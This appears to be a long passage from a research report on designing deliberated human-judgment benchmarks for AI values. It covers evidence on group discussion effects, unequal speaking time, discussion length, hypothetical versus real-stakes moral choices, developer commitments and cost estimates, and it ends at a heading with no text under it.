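shift = 1.60 × support + 0.47 × support × justification + other terms

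where both support and justification are measured from their averages. If the statements in one room were half a point more supportive than in another, its opinion moved 0.8 points further towards the proposal. If its statements also scored one point above average for justification, the predicted difference rose to about 1.0. New ideas had no such effect. "Justification" has a narrow meaning here, because the model was asked about examples and anecdotes. A vivid story about a cousin's medical bills could score higher than a careful argument without examples.

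On an average proposal, 28% of participants made no statement. Their opinions also moved in the direction of what others had said, by 1.19 points for each point of support compared with 1.60. The whole pattern is therefore less likely to come from people announcing changes of mind they had already made.

It still doesn't prove that the statements changed opinions. Participants had read a briefing beforehand, and anyone it had already persuaded would both speak in favour and report a higher score afterwards. Looking only at silent participants rules out that explanation for their own answers, but they may have kept quiet because others had already said what they were coming to think. Something else in the room, such as a friendly mood, could affect both the talk and the answers. The analysis also treats the 460 averages as independent, although they come from only 116 rooms, so the published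 margins understate the uncertainty.

An experiment would have to change what people hear without changing who is in the room. Organisers could record one speaker supporting a proposal twice, once with an example and once without, make the same pair of recordings for the opposing side, and play a randomly chosen recording in each room. Comparing the rooms' final answers would show how much a position or an example persuades. The platform's nudges could provide a more natural test. For each item, five rooms could get nudges with arguments in favour and the other five could get arguments against. But nudges prompt so few statements that the effect might be only a tenth of a point, and detecting an effect that small would take well over 1,000 discussions on each side. A large benchmark would have enough discussions, but hardly anything smaller would.

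None of this shows that privileged speakers' views prevail. Kim checked whether each room's opinion moved towards the initial views of its men, its white members, its more educated members, or various combinations of these. It did so in 48% to 58% of cases, depending on how privilege was defined, and chance would give 50%. The figure for men was 55%, which could reflect slight influence, or chance among eleven overlapping comparisons. Kim also tested whether individuals moved towards the views of the most expressive quarter of their room. They moved towards them on ranked-choice voting and away from them on letting vulnerable communities set the Climate Corps' priorities, with no clear effect overall on the other six proposals. Less educated participants moved towards the most expressive members' views on a wealth tax and a regional minimum wage, but away from them on funding the Climate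 Corps.

The two studies are consistent if people respond more to what is said in a room than to who says it. They are also consistent if influence exists but varies too much by topic to detect with 116 rooms.

### When unequal talk distorts a verdict

A benchmark builder who collects private answers can tolerate quite unequal speaking time. Suppose a room has equal numbers of men and women, and 70% of the men and 40% of the women support a proposal, for 55% overall. If the men speak 54% longer, the larger of Kim's two figures, supporters get about 58% of the speaking time. Even if the link in *Beyond Polarization* were entirely causal, those extra 3 percentage points would move the room's average by only about 0.1 on the ten-point scale.

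One dominant speaker can cause a larger error. If a room of ten is evenly split and one supporter does half the talking while the other nine share the rest equally, supporters get 72% of the talk. The same calculation gives a shift of about 0.7 points, nearly as large as the average shift on the automated platform in Finland. This would be a serious error if each item had only one room, but with ten rooms, the dominant speakers will usually not all take the same side. If every room had one, and each was equally likely to support or oppose the proposal, the typical error in the average would fall to about 0.2 points.

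Adding more rooms does not help if the same reasons are missing from all of them. If black participants speak less across the whole event, discussions of police searches may lack experiences that few others can describe, and this omission will affect everyone's private answers. The harm is smaller if the briefing covers what the speakers leave out. Unequal speaking time also matters more when a builder uses the transcripts, for example to train a model on people's reasons, because someone who speaks for eighteen minutes then contributes far more data than someone who says nothing.

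Limiting the number of turns would help somewhat. In the worked example, a maximum of three turns each would free three of the twenty. If nobody else took them, the group would talk less and the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.50 to 0.42. If the two silent people took them, it would fall to 0.27. The drawback is that people who spoke more often in the Stanford data also tended to give slightly better-justified statements.

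Benchmark builders can correct for who joined by giving more weight to the answers of an under-represented group, but weighting can't change the arguments that everyone heard. Dropping rooms with a high Gini coefficient is also risky, because people in a room may stay quiet because they agree, and removing such rooms would make opinion look more divided than it is.

Random assignment to rooms helps more, because it keeps talkative people with similar views from gathering in one room, provided that latecomers aren't all placed together. It works best with several rooms per item. To bring out reasons that would otherwise go unspoken, organisers could ask everyone to type one consideration before the discussion starts. All ten people can write at once, so this would take only a minute or two of the fifteen, and participants could read points that their authors would never have queued to make.

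## How much discussion time an issue needs

The fifteen minutes per item in the running example are a guess. The full plan would take about 42,000 participant-hours at five minutes per item, 125,000 at fifteen, and 500,000 at an hour. Practice varies far more. In one experiment, groups had two minutes to agree on a moral question, while DemocracyNext tells organisers of citizens' assemblies to allow at least four full days unless they can justify less.

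A builder could let people talk until their opinions stop changing, but opinions also change for reasons unrelated to discussion, and some real changes don't show up in an average.

### Separating reflection from noise

Some people change their answer when asked the same question twice. In Revel's experiment on AI-guided reflection, described earlier, participants rated a policy on a seven-point scale. About a third of them then watched an unrelated seven-minute video and rated the policy again. Of that group, 17.4% gave a different rating, although nobody had discussed the policy with them.

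A net shift can also hide movement. Suppose five people rate a proposal from 0 to 10, and their discussion could end in either of two ways:

| Person | Before | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| E | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Both outcomes contain the same five ratings, and both raise the average from 5.4 to 6.4. In the first, everyone moves up by a point. In the second, A becomes a supporter and D has doubts. *Beyond Polarization* calls this kind of reordering opinion mixing and measures it with Kendall's tau:

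τ = (pairs of people who keep their order − pairs who swap) ÷ all pairs

Five people make ten pairs. In the first outcome, every pair keeps its order, so τ = 1. In the second, A overtakes B, C and D, and C overtakes D. Four pairs swap and six don't, so τ = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. A complete reversal would give −1. Many people tie on an 11-point scale, so the researchers give each person a tiny random number and add it to that person's rating in both surveys. Two people who tie in both surveys then count as keeping their order.

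The researchers applied this measure to two forums that Meta held on the Stanford platform, the 2022 metaverse event and a 2023 forum about generative AI. In the first, 6,342 deliberators completed both surveys, and a control group of 6,101 people answered the surveys without deliberating. In the second, these groups had 1,529 and 1,094 people. Tau was lower among deliberators than controls on 69 of 71 questions in the first forum (97%) and on 41 of 44 in the second (93%). Typical values in 2022 were 0.25 for deliberators and 0.30 for controls. In 2023, they were 0.33 for deliberators and 0.39 for controls.

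The effect is very consistent but small. In the 2022 control group, about 35% of pairs changed order on a typical question just because people answered twice. Deliberation raised that to about 38%. A low tau doesn't prove that people reflected, since careless answers would lower it too, so the gap between the groups is more informative than either figure alone.

The control groups also show that a simple before-and-after survey can mislead. In 2022, the controls' answers became more alike on 69 of the 71 questions, while the spread of opinion among deliberators grew on 28. Without controls, organisers might have credited deliberation with bringing people together, when being asked again has the same effect.

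Tau is useful for testing short discussions, even though people changing places doesn't affect a verdict. If people who talked for five minutes changed places no more than people who were only surveyed, and the two groups' distributions of answers were no different, the builder would have no evidence that the discussion did anything.

### Reading, reflecting and talking

Participants in the Meta forums read a briefing, talked in up to four sessions and heard experts. If only one of these changed their opinions, a benchmark could save time by dropping the others.

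A weekend poll in New Haven, Connecticut, tested part of this in 2002. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues report in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* that 133 people considered the future of the local airport and whether towns should share property-tax revenue from new businesses. Everyone received a briefing on both issues. On Saturday morning, eight randomly chosen groups discussed the airport and eight discussed tax sharing, both in small groups and in a session with experts. Everyone then answered questions on both issues before the groups switched topics.

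The tax index ran from −1, for towns keeping all their revenue, to 1, for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing. Groups that had discussed the issue moved 0.31 towards sharing. The others, who had only the briefing and any conversations at home, moved 0.01 away from it. After they discussed it too, they moved 0.32 towards sharing. On the airport, groups that had discussed it moved 0.17 towards ending passenger service and the others moved 0.09. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance.

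The researchers think the airport discussion had less effect because people already knew the arguments. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles about the airport and mentioned tax sharing seven times. At the start, participants correctly answered 39% of the factual questions about the airport and 25% of those about tax sharing. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing two issues that also differed in other ways.

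A much larger experiment in Tanzania also found that information alone did little to change opinions. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, surveyed 2,001 adults about what the country should do with newly discovered natural gas. Some watched a balanced video of about 30 minutes. Others watched it and later received an invitation to two days of small-group discussion and questions to experts. The video improved people's knowledge but did not significantly change any of five indices of policy opinion. Among those also invited to deliberate, support for exporting gas rose by 0.27 standard deviations compared with the control group, and support for giving the revenue to households as cash fell by 0.29. Opinion on whether to save or spend the money did not change, so even two days of discussion may not alter a verdict.

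Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and reached a different conclusion. Jurors changed their attitudes more while taking in information than during the formal discussion that followed. The study had no control group, and the information phase came first, when jurors had the most room to change. A jury's information phase may also involve more thought than watching a video in a village. Still, the result suggests that people may do much of their thinking before discussion begins.

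If so, private reflection might replace some of the talk. In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues randomly assigned several hundred constituents of two American senators to three groups. One group discussed immigration online, another worked through the same videos and trade-offs alone, and the third could use the material but didn't have to. Working alone brought benefits, but discussion brought almost twice as many. The researchers measured outcomes such as satisfaction, knowledge and whether people said they had changed their minds, but did not test whether the two methods led to the same policy opinions.

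Revel's experiment comes closer to answering that. Its 1,173 participants spent seven minutes reflecting with a chatbot, reflecting alone in writing, or watching the unrelated video. They then met in groups of three to discuss public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid, or police use of live facial recognition. The chatbot's advantage of 0.31 standard deviations was in how well people justified their views and treated counterarguments, not in what they concluded. This means about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group.

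Better discussion did not lead to more change. The figures below are average movements on the seven-point scale, in either direction:

| Before the discussion | Change before discussion | Change over the whole session |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection with a chatbot | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Reflection alone | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 0.24 | 0.79 |

The differences in the last column are well within what chance would produce. Reflection with the chatbot mostly brought forward changes that would otherwise have happened during the discussion, and average opinion moved in the same direction in all three conditions. Seven minutes of reflection for each of 100 people on 5,000 items would take about 58,000 participant-hours, nearly half as much as the discussions. Benchmark builders who want only the final answers have little reason to add this step, though it may be worthwhile if they also want the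 transcripts.

### Two minutes on a moral question

The experiment with two-minute discussions, reported in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019), took place at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. Audience members rated the behaviour in four short scenarios from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). Groups of three people sitting next to each other then had up to two minutes per scenario to try to agree on a shared rating. Afterwards, everyone rated each scenario again in private. The analysis covers 3,288 people in 1,096 groups.

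| Scenario | Average before | Average after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult siblings secretly have safe, consensual sex once | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Parents smother a crying baby to save the family from soldiers | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| A couple choose a legal abortion at 20 weeks | 5.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Researchers delete an AI that asks them not to | 6.6 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

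Average ratings barely changed, but many individuals changed theirs. Of the participants with extreme views, 45.5% changed their rating. In a separate experiment, 98 students rated the same scenarios twice with a geography quiz in between, and only 12.8% of those with extreme views changed theirs. The students were younger than the audience and assignment to the two settings was not random, so the exact difference is uncertain, but it is too large to be explained by answering twice.

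The small net shifts are harder to interpret. Students who started below 5 moved up by 0.27 points on average without any discussion, so some of the 0.7-point rise for the siblings may have come from answering again.

The task also differed from a deliberative poll in that groups were looking for a number that all three members could accept. They found one in roughly 73% of discussions, and people with middling views and high confidence had the most influence on that number. Someone who has just agreed to a 5 may then write down a 5 in private to be consistent. But compromise can't fully explain the private ratings, because they became more spread out on three of the four scenarios. Navajas and colleagues found that the group's average moved towards the middle of the scale in 42.5% of discussions and away from it in 41.1%.

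Two minutes of discussion were therefore enough to change people's answers, but nobody knows whether those answers had settled. With a third minute, someone might have raised an objection that led some people to return to their original answers.

How long each person can speak depends as much on the size of the group as on the length of the discussion. Three people sharing two minutes get 40 seconds each, while ten people sharing fifteen minutes get 90 seconds each. A group of three could give everyone 90 seconds in four and a half minutes. The larger group would hear more views, but each person would spend 90% of the time listening.

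### Why assemblies take days

DemocracyNext suggests six to ten days for many smaller or local issues and notes that many national assemblies have lasted 15 to 25 days. Its common-sense test is whether organisers would trust an assembly's recommendations after a given amount of time. The advice draws on nearly 300 assemblies and the judgment of practitioners, but nobody ran the same assembly at two lengths to see whether the recommendations differed.

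Benchmark participants only have to rate a proposal in private, so they can skip an assembly's drafting and negotiation. They still need some of the learning, and for some issues learning takes up most of the time.

The moral scenarios in Buenos Aires needed almost no discussion time. A speaker read out a few sentences that contained everything participants were supposed to consider. Whether the parents should have smothered the baby depends on what people value, and another hour of expert evidence would hardly help. Tax sharing needed more time, because after a two-minute discussion people's opinions on the proposal would mostly have been guesses. On Friday evening, few participants in New Haven could have said whether state law allowed it or which towns had the highest rates, but by Sunday the group answered 60% of the factual questions about it correctly.

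Many benchmark items fall between these. For example, whether a chatbot should report a user's threat to the police depends partly on how often such reports are mistaken, though the question may look self-contained. After a pilot discussion, a builder could ask participants what they had wanted to know. If many name the same missing fact, adding it to the briefing would probably help more than adding five minutes of discussion.

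### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments randomly assigned groups to shorter or longer discussions of the same issue. The 2012 American trial described in the previous section comes closest, since its formats ranged from two hours to two and a half days. But group size also varied, and the word counts, which show who talked, don't measure how opinions differed.

Evidence on discussion time is weak when the time is not randomly assigned. In the student event on the Stanford platform, *Beyond Polarization* found no clear link between the number of statements a room made about a proposal and the change in the room's average opinion. Rooms averaged 13 to 14 scored statements per proposal. But the analysis tested whether longer discussions made people more favourable. If they made some rooms more favourable and others less so, the effects would cancel out and length would appear not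 to matter. Rooms could also vote to move on, so short discussions may have been ones where people had little left to say.

A direct test would keep the proposal, briefing and group size the same and vary only the discussion time. For each of 100 items, ten rooms of ten people could talk for 5 minutes, ten for 15 and ten for 45. This would take about 10,800 participant-hours, less than a tenth of the hours in the full plan. Builders could then estimate how far verdicts typically differ between lengths, subtracting the differences expected by chance, as in the comparison of online and in-person groups. Each length would need separate rooms because stopping one room three times to survey it would change the answers. The items should include both moral scenarios and policy questions, since averaging over the two could lead builders to choose a length that suits neither.

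### Whether the changes last

A verdict that participants no longer hold within a week would be a poor standard for a model. They might have forgotten the reasons that persuaded them, or they might only have gone along with the group. Either way, there would be less reason to prefer their answer after discussion to the one they gave before it.

The best evidence of lasting changes in opinion comes from Tanzania, where interviewers phoned people weeks after the event and reached 93% of the original sample. The shifts on gas exports and cash payments were still present at that point. Sandefur and colleagues did not report answers from the day the event ended, so some of the original effect may have faded before the calls.

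The evidence on effects a year after deliberation is mostly about behaviour. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* followed participants in an American poll on five national issues and found that, about a year later, they voted significantly differently from a control group. The paper attributes this to greater political engagement. People can become more engaged and still return to their old view on a particular tax, so the result doesn't show that deliberated answers to policy questions last. The effect that remained a year after the American climate poll was also on people's choice of party.

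All of these events lasted a day or more. The surveys in Buenos Aires and in the experiment on reflection came straight after the discussion, so they can't show whether a change made in minutes lasts. A benchmark builder could find out cheaply by asking the same questions a month later, both to a sample of participants and to people who had only taken the surveys. If changes from short discussions faded while changes from longer ones lasted, the extra time would be justified even if both led to the same answers on the day.

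### A working range

Until someone tests duration directly, a builder has to choose a length from indirect evidence. These are reasonable starting points for a pilot:

| Kind of item | Discussion time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moral scenario with all the facts in a paragraph | 2–5 minutes in a group of three, or 7–15 in a room of ten | Fairly high that some answers will change, low that they will have settled |
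| Policy dispute that most people already know | 10–20 minutes after a short briefing | Low |
| Unfamiliar policy with technical trade-offs | 45 minutes to half a day, with a full briefing and access to experts | Fairly high that 15 minutes is too short, low on how much is enough |

In the first row, the figures for a room of ten give each person about as much speaking time as they would have in a group of three. The second row relies mainly on Revel's experiment, where sessions averaged 30 minutes, including the briefing, reflection, discussion and surveys. Opinions on two of the three policies shifted by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

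The upper end of the third row comes from New Haven, where one morning with experts changed opinions on tax sharing. The lower end may be too optimistic. In Finland, participants on the automated platform spent about 50 minutes in rooms on each initiative, but their opinions on fuel prices changed much less than those of people who met in a hotel.

Varying the discussion length would not necessarily reduce the total participant time. Suppose ten rooms of ten people discuss each of the 5,000 items, spending 7 minutes on each of 4,000 self-contained scenarios and an hour on each of 1,000 unfamiliar policy questions. The total would be about 147,000 participant-hours, more than the original 125,000, and the policy questions would account for two thirds of it.

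## Imagined scenarios compared with decisions that take effect

Extra discussion time helps only if people use it to think, and participants in a benchmark study may have little reason to. Most benchmark items describe invented cases, and the answers affect no one. But members of a citizens' assembly know that a public authority has promised to respond to their recommendations, and the Finns in the Citizens' Parliament discussed real petitions. Much of the case for deliberation is based on events like these, so a benchmark builder needs to know whether people judge differently when their answers have consequences.

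### Why people may think harder when their answer counts

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished between an accuracy motive, where people want the right conclusion, whatever it is, and a directional motive, where they want a particular conclusion and look for reasons to justify it. Fishkin's research group uses this distinction to explain why Democrats and Republicans moved closer together in deliberative polls. The group thinks participants aim for accuracy because they expect their views to matter and have to give each other reasons.

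The experiments in Kunda's review are better evidence about the effect of giving reasons than about the effect of having influence. In most of them, people expected to justify their judgment to others, which made them less dependent on first impressions, for example when judging guilt in a simulated murder trial. One group of studies also included people who believed that their evaluation would affect somebody's life, which is closer to a verdict that takes effect. If having to give reasons accounts for most of the effect, invented cases lose little, since people deliberating together have to defend what they say about those too.

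Expecting to have to justify a judgment reduced people's bias only if the expectation came before they saw the evidence. Organisers who want participants to feel that their answers count should therefore tell them before the briefing, because an announcement just before the final survey would probably come too late. Being motivated also doesn't give people a method they lack. In one study, irrelevant details had more influence on people who expected to justify their predictions than on people who did not.

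### What people imagine and what they do

Another weakness of invented cases is that people can answer generously without giving anything up. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive a series of 20 painful electric shocks. Participants could pay up to £1 each time to weaken or stop the shock. At the end they could keep the rest of the money, multiplied by up to ten. They watched the shocks on video, not knowing it was prerecorded. Another 26 people read a short description and said what they would do.

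In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) removed self-interest from the choice. Students stood before two cages while a 20-second timer ran down. Five mice in one cage would then receive a painful shock, unless the student pressed a button to shock a single mouse in the other cage instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Other students only read about the situation.

In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford replied with their earlier experiment, in which participants could make one child in a Ugandan orphanage lose a meal so that five others kept theirs. *Ends versus Means*, by Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2022), reports an experiment with human lives at stake. A donation of €380 would pay to treat five people with tuberculosis in one Indian state, saving one life on average. Participants could redirect it to another state,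 where the researchers would triple it, saving three. Some participants knew their decision had a 10% chance of taking effect, and others knew it had none.

| Choice | Imagined | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the £20 kept while a stranger receives shocks (FeldmanHall and colleagues) | 8% | 63% |
| People who shock one mouse to spare five (Bostyn and colleagues) | 66% | 84% |
| British participants who take one child's meal to save five (Colman and colleagues) | 91% | 80% |
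| Chinese participants who do the same (Colman and colleagues) | 73% | 49% |
| People who give up one patient's life to save three (Bénabou and colleagues) | about 75% | about 75% |

People were far more selfish when the money was real than when it was imagined. Students were more willing to harm one mouse to spare five when the mice were real, but people were less willing to make a similar trade with real meals for orphans. Using real patients made no difference. Bostyn suggested that people answering on paper can choose whatever is most socially acceptable because they won't have to live with the result (Medical Xpress, 2018). That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the meals had the opposite effect. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) point out that the orphans were far away and that the experiment brought them extra meals whatever anyone chose. People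 may treat withholding a benefit differently from causing pain. Whatever the reason, the effects vary too much for a benchmark builder to correct imagined answers by a standard amount.

The tuberculosis experiment is the cleanest of these tests because both groups faced the same choice on the same screen. If its 593 participants were split evenly between the two conditions, the 90% interval for the difference would be about ±6 percentage points, which would rule out an effect as large as the 18-point effect found with the mice. However, people may treat a 10% chance as though it were zero.

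FeldmanHall and colleagues also found that much of the gap between real and imagined choices came from missing detail. In another version, 15 people met the other volunteer, felt a sample shock and made all 20 decisions, but knew that the money and shocks were imaginary. They chose money over the other person's comfort about as readily as people who had real money. If their answers varied as much as those in the real version, the 90% interval around the difference between these two groups would extend about £3 either way. By comparison, the gap between the real choices and those based on a short description was £11. Some of that gap may also reflect the question format, since people who read the description made one overall decision instead of 20 small ones.

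A benchmark builder could therefore make invented cases more lifelike without giving them real consequences. But the added detail would take longer to read, and the builder would have to include it in the tested model's prompt so that the people and the model answer the same question.

### Whether imagined answers predict real choices

A group's verdict stays the same if its members answer differently when a decision takes effect but their changes cancel out. Still, if people's answers to imagined scenarios were unrelated to what they do, it would be harder to treat those answers as considered judgments.

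Bostyn and colleagues first thought the link between students' judgments of imagined dilemmas and their real decisions was very weak. Students' ratings of ten traditional dilemmas predicted whether they said they would shock the single mouse, but did not significantly predict whether they actually pressed the button. Evans and Brandt then showed that the difference between these two results was not significant. Bostyn and Roets accepted that their study had been too small to settle the question.

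Later experiments found a link between imagined and real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people decided whether two volunteers should receive a real shock or a third should receive it instead. Their answers to traditional dilemmas predicted these choices moderately well according to the study's abstract, though Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) had 301 people decide which of their fellow participants would lose a $1 bonus, and one randomly drawn scenario took effect. Their answers to imagined trolley problems four or five years earlier predicted some of these decisions, including whether they consistently minimised the number of lost bonuses. The evidence was weaker on whether they actively caused needless losses, and the stakes were small.

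Giving volunteers shocks also revealed considerations that a short scenario would have left out. Participants faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mainly to spread the pain fairly. Some thought that two people suffering together at least had each other. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. A benchmark item could mention who had already suffered, but only if its writer realised that this mattered.

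### The case for keeping stakes low

In the Cambridge experiment, everyone with real money kept some of it, while only 7% of those who read the description said they would. Few people would want a model to recommend shocking a stranger for cash just because people do it. An invented case lets participants say what they think is right with none of their own money at stake, and a benchmark builder may prefer that answer.

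Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defend imagined dilemmas on the related ground that few people ever face such a choice, but everyone judges those who do. Colman and colleagues likewise argue that moral judgments are worth studying even when behaviour departs from them. In one of their experiments, fewer people approved of dragging a single child's photo into the path of the threat than of clicking a switch, but the researchers found no significant difference in how often people did each. Most value benchmarks concern what is acceptable, so judgments are usually the right human reference for them. Real choices would be more relevant to a test of what a model does when it acts on someone's behalf.

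This defence is weaker when an item involves a sacrifice by people like the participants. Someone who will never pay a tax can support it without facing its cost. Economists use the term hypothetical bias for a related problem, in which people often say they would pay more for something than they do when they have to pay. Participants may not notice the problem in themselves. Before the Cambridge experiment, 74% of 88 people predicted that real stakes would make others less willing to inflict shocks, but real stakes made people more willing.

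Responses to imagined cases may be accurate for comparisons even when they are inaccurate for levels. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports an online task with imaginary shocks and money. People gave up profit to reduce shocks in 46% of trials when the shocks would go to someone else and in 37% when the shocks would go to themselves. Earlier research had found the same pattern. A score such as Δ depends on levels, but a benchmark builder who doubts the levels could still check whether a model ranks items in the same order as people do.

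### A developer's promise to act

The simplest way to give a discussion real stakes is for an AI developer to promise to do something with the results. It could promise only to publish them, to reply to each verdict with reasons, or to adopt each verdict unless it publishes an objection. Company-sponsored exercises have differed in how directly they could affect a product. The Americans who used Polis for Anthropic helped draft principles for a language model. A forum about how chatbots in general should behave, like the one Meta held in 2023, leaves the sponsor freer to decide what to do with the results.

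A promise has an effect only if participants believe it. In *Rebuilding Trust?*, Kim, Dale and Tsoir studied how Meta's 2023 forum affected trust in the company. They describe mixed findings in earlier research on whether mini-publics build trust in their sponsors. For a benchmark, participants need that trust before they read the briefing, so trust that develops by the end comes too late. A developer could help by stating in advance which decisions are open and when it will report back, and by letting an outside body check that it did.

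A credible promise to act on the result can also give participants the wrong reasons to favour a conclusion. Someone who uses a chatbot for work may resist an inconvenient restriction, and someone who dislikes the company may choose whatever would cost it most. Random selection limits organised campaigns, but it can't make participants indifferent to the result.

The promise also complicates measurement. If the developer trains its model to follow the verdicts, the model will score well on those items even if it would disagree with people on others. To test whether it agrees on other items, the builder would have to keep enough of them secret from the developer, and the promise could not cover those items while they stayed secret.

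### A lottery for a few items

A developer could commit to acting on a few randomly chosen verdicts instead of all of them. In the running example, suppose it draws 50 of the 5,000 items after the discussions and follows the majority's answer on each for six months. Each item then has a 1% chance of being drawn, and a participant who discusses twenty items has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, chance that at least one takes effect. Bénabou and colleagues show that such a lottery can work in practice. They carried out 23 participants' decisions, which paid for the treatment of 265 patients and saved an estimated 53 lives.

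Nobody knows beforehand which items will count, so participants have a reason to take all of them seriously, but it is a weak one. The lottery has a 0.01 chance of drawing any given item. If 100 people answer a drawn item and opinion is evenly split, a single answer changes the outcome about 8% of the time, so its overall chance of changing a decision is 0.01 × 0.08, or roughly 1 in 1,250. This weak incentive is the problem of "rational ignorance" that Stanford wants deliberation to overcome.

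A low chance can also leave hypothetical bias in place. Imagine a participant who thinks that a chatbot ought to refuse a certain kind of request, although she often makes such requests herself. Let v be the satisfaction she gets from giving the principled answer, c the inconvenience to her if it takes effect, and p the chance that her answer brings this about. She gives the principled answer if

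v > p × c

If v is 1 and c is 5, she gives it whenever p is below 20%. At 1% she answers as she would in an imaginary case, but at 100% she chooses convenience. Someone who cares only about outcomes has a v of 0 and gives the same answer at any p above zero. Bénabou and colleagues cite experiments by Chen and Schonger that suggest people have both kinds of motive. In those experiments, more people chose to donate as the consequences of a donation became more hypothetical.

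Many items could not enter the lottery. A developer can change how its chatbot handles threats of violence, but nobody can enact a verdict on parents who smothered a baby to save their family. For a quarrel over a wedding invitation, the developer could change only the advice its model gives. Before the discussions, it would also have to exclude options that are illegal or that it would refuse to carry out, because a veto after the draw would break the promise. If only 1,000 items remained, drawing 50 would give each of them a 5% chance and the other 4,000 no chance. Organisers would have to tell participants which items were eligible. Colman and colleagues object to deceiving participants partly because people who have been misled become suspicious of later studies, and a benchmark that recruits thousands of people depends on their trust.

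### Testing stakes within deliberation

The deliberation experiments described so far varied the format, the information or the topic, but not what participants expected to happen to their verdict. A lottery would make it possible to test this without deceiving participants. The test could use 200 items on which a developer was able to act, with thirty rooms discussing each item. Before the briefing, ten rooms would learn that the majority's answer would take effect if the lottery drew the item, ten that the developer would reply to their verdict, and ten that their verdict was for research only. At fifteen minutes per discussion, this would take 15,000 participant-hours, or 12% of the full plan.

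The average difference between any two of these conditions would have a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, ignoring the influence of people in the same room on each other. Since real stakes pushed answers in opposite directions for mice and for meals, the builders would also have to estimate the typical difference on single items, as in the comparison of online and in-person groups. They could score the transcripts to see whether people gave better reasons when more was at stake. Drawing 50 of these 200 items would give each a 25% chance of taking effect. If that didn't change answers or reasons, a 1% chance probably wouldn't either.

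## What one deliberated verdict costs

The figures so far are in participant-hours. Anyone deciding whether to fund a deliberated benchmark also needs a monetary figure to compare with the price of an ordinary survey.

The cost per item combines several terms:

cost per item = ( F + N × (r + w × h) + s × R + b × I ) ÷ I

F is the fixed cost of organising the project, including the software. N is the number of participants, r is the cost of recruiting each one, w is their hourly pay plus any fees, and h is the paid hours per person. s is the cost of supervising one room for one hour, and R is the total number of room-hours. b is the cost of a briefing for one item, and I is the number of items.

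Software that runs the rooms lowers s, and a language model that drafts briefings lowers b. Neither reduces r, w or h much, because organisers still have to find people and pay them for the time they spend listening to each other. The fixed cost F adds little to each item only when many items share it. If F is $500,000, it adds $10,000 to each of 50 items, but $100 to each of 5,000.

### What organisers pay now

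Involve, a British charity that runs citizens' assemblies, gives a budget in its *Frequently asked questions* for a local assembly of about 50 people over 32 hours. The items total £66,000 to £107,500, or £41 to £67 per participant-hour. Venue and catering account for £7,500 to £15,000, and facilitators, support staff and their travel for another £20,000 to £30,000. If an automated online format removed all of these expenses, 58% of the budget would remain, mainly for recruitment, payments to participants and preparation. Moving online also adds costs for equipment, training, specialist software and probably more design work, according to Sandover and colleagues.

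Involve's itemised figures may be too low. The charity's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* gives a range of £150,000 to £750,000 for 50 to 250 people, and its *How much does a citizens' jury cost?* gives £60,000 to £200,000 for 12 to 30. North American prices are similar. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* (2025) reports a budget of about US$550,000 for an assembly on whether two Canadian municipalities should merge. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* gives a wider range, from $26,000 for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France. Even at Involve's lowest price for an assembly, £150,000, holding a separate one for each of 5,000 items would cost £750 million.

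A deliberative poll covers many more questions, but published budgets for online polls are hard to find. NJTPA's *Deliberative Polling*, a guide from a New Jersey transport planning agency, lists the components of an in-person poll and warns that the total cost is likely to be high. Estimating the cost of an online poll means adding up its parts, starting with people's time.

### Participant-hours per question

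Gelauff and colleagues report how long participants spent in rooms at each large event on the Stanford platform. Dividing those hours by the number of opinion questions in the survey gives a rough cost per verdict:

| Event | Participant-hours | Questions | Hours per question | Hours per question per 100 final respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum on the metaverse, 2022 | 19,060 | 71 | 268 | 4.2 |
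| Meta forum on generative AI, 2023 | 3,243 | 44 | 74 | 4.8 |
| American climate poll, 2021 | 4,219 | 72 | 59 | 6.1 |
| Running example | 125,000 | 5,000 | 25 | 25 |

The 2022 forum's figure in the fourth column is high only because the forum had so many participants. Per 100 people who completed both surveys, all three events spent between four and six hours on each question. The running example spends 25 hours, about five times as much as the 2023 forum.

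The forums were cheaper because each question got less discussion. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 agenda of 38 proposals grouped into twelve topics. The schedule allowed 3.8 hours in discussion rooms, or 19 minutes per topic and six per proposal. Participants attended for an average of two hours, which leaves about three minutes per proposal, before subtracting time for instructions and for drafting questions to the experts. That may be enough when several proposals raise the same trade-off, such as how far a chatbot should personalise its answers. Covering five unrelated questions in one discussion would be hard.

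### Pricing the 5,000 items

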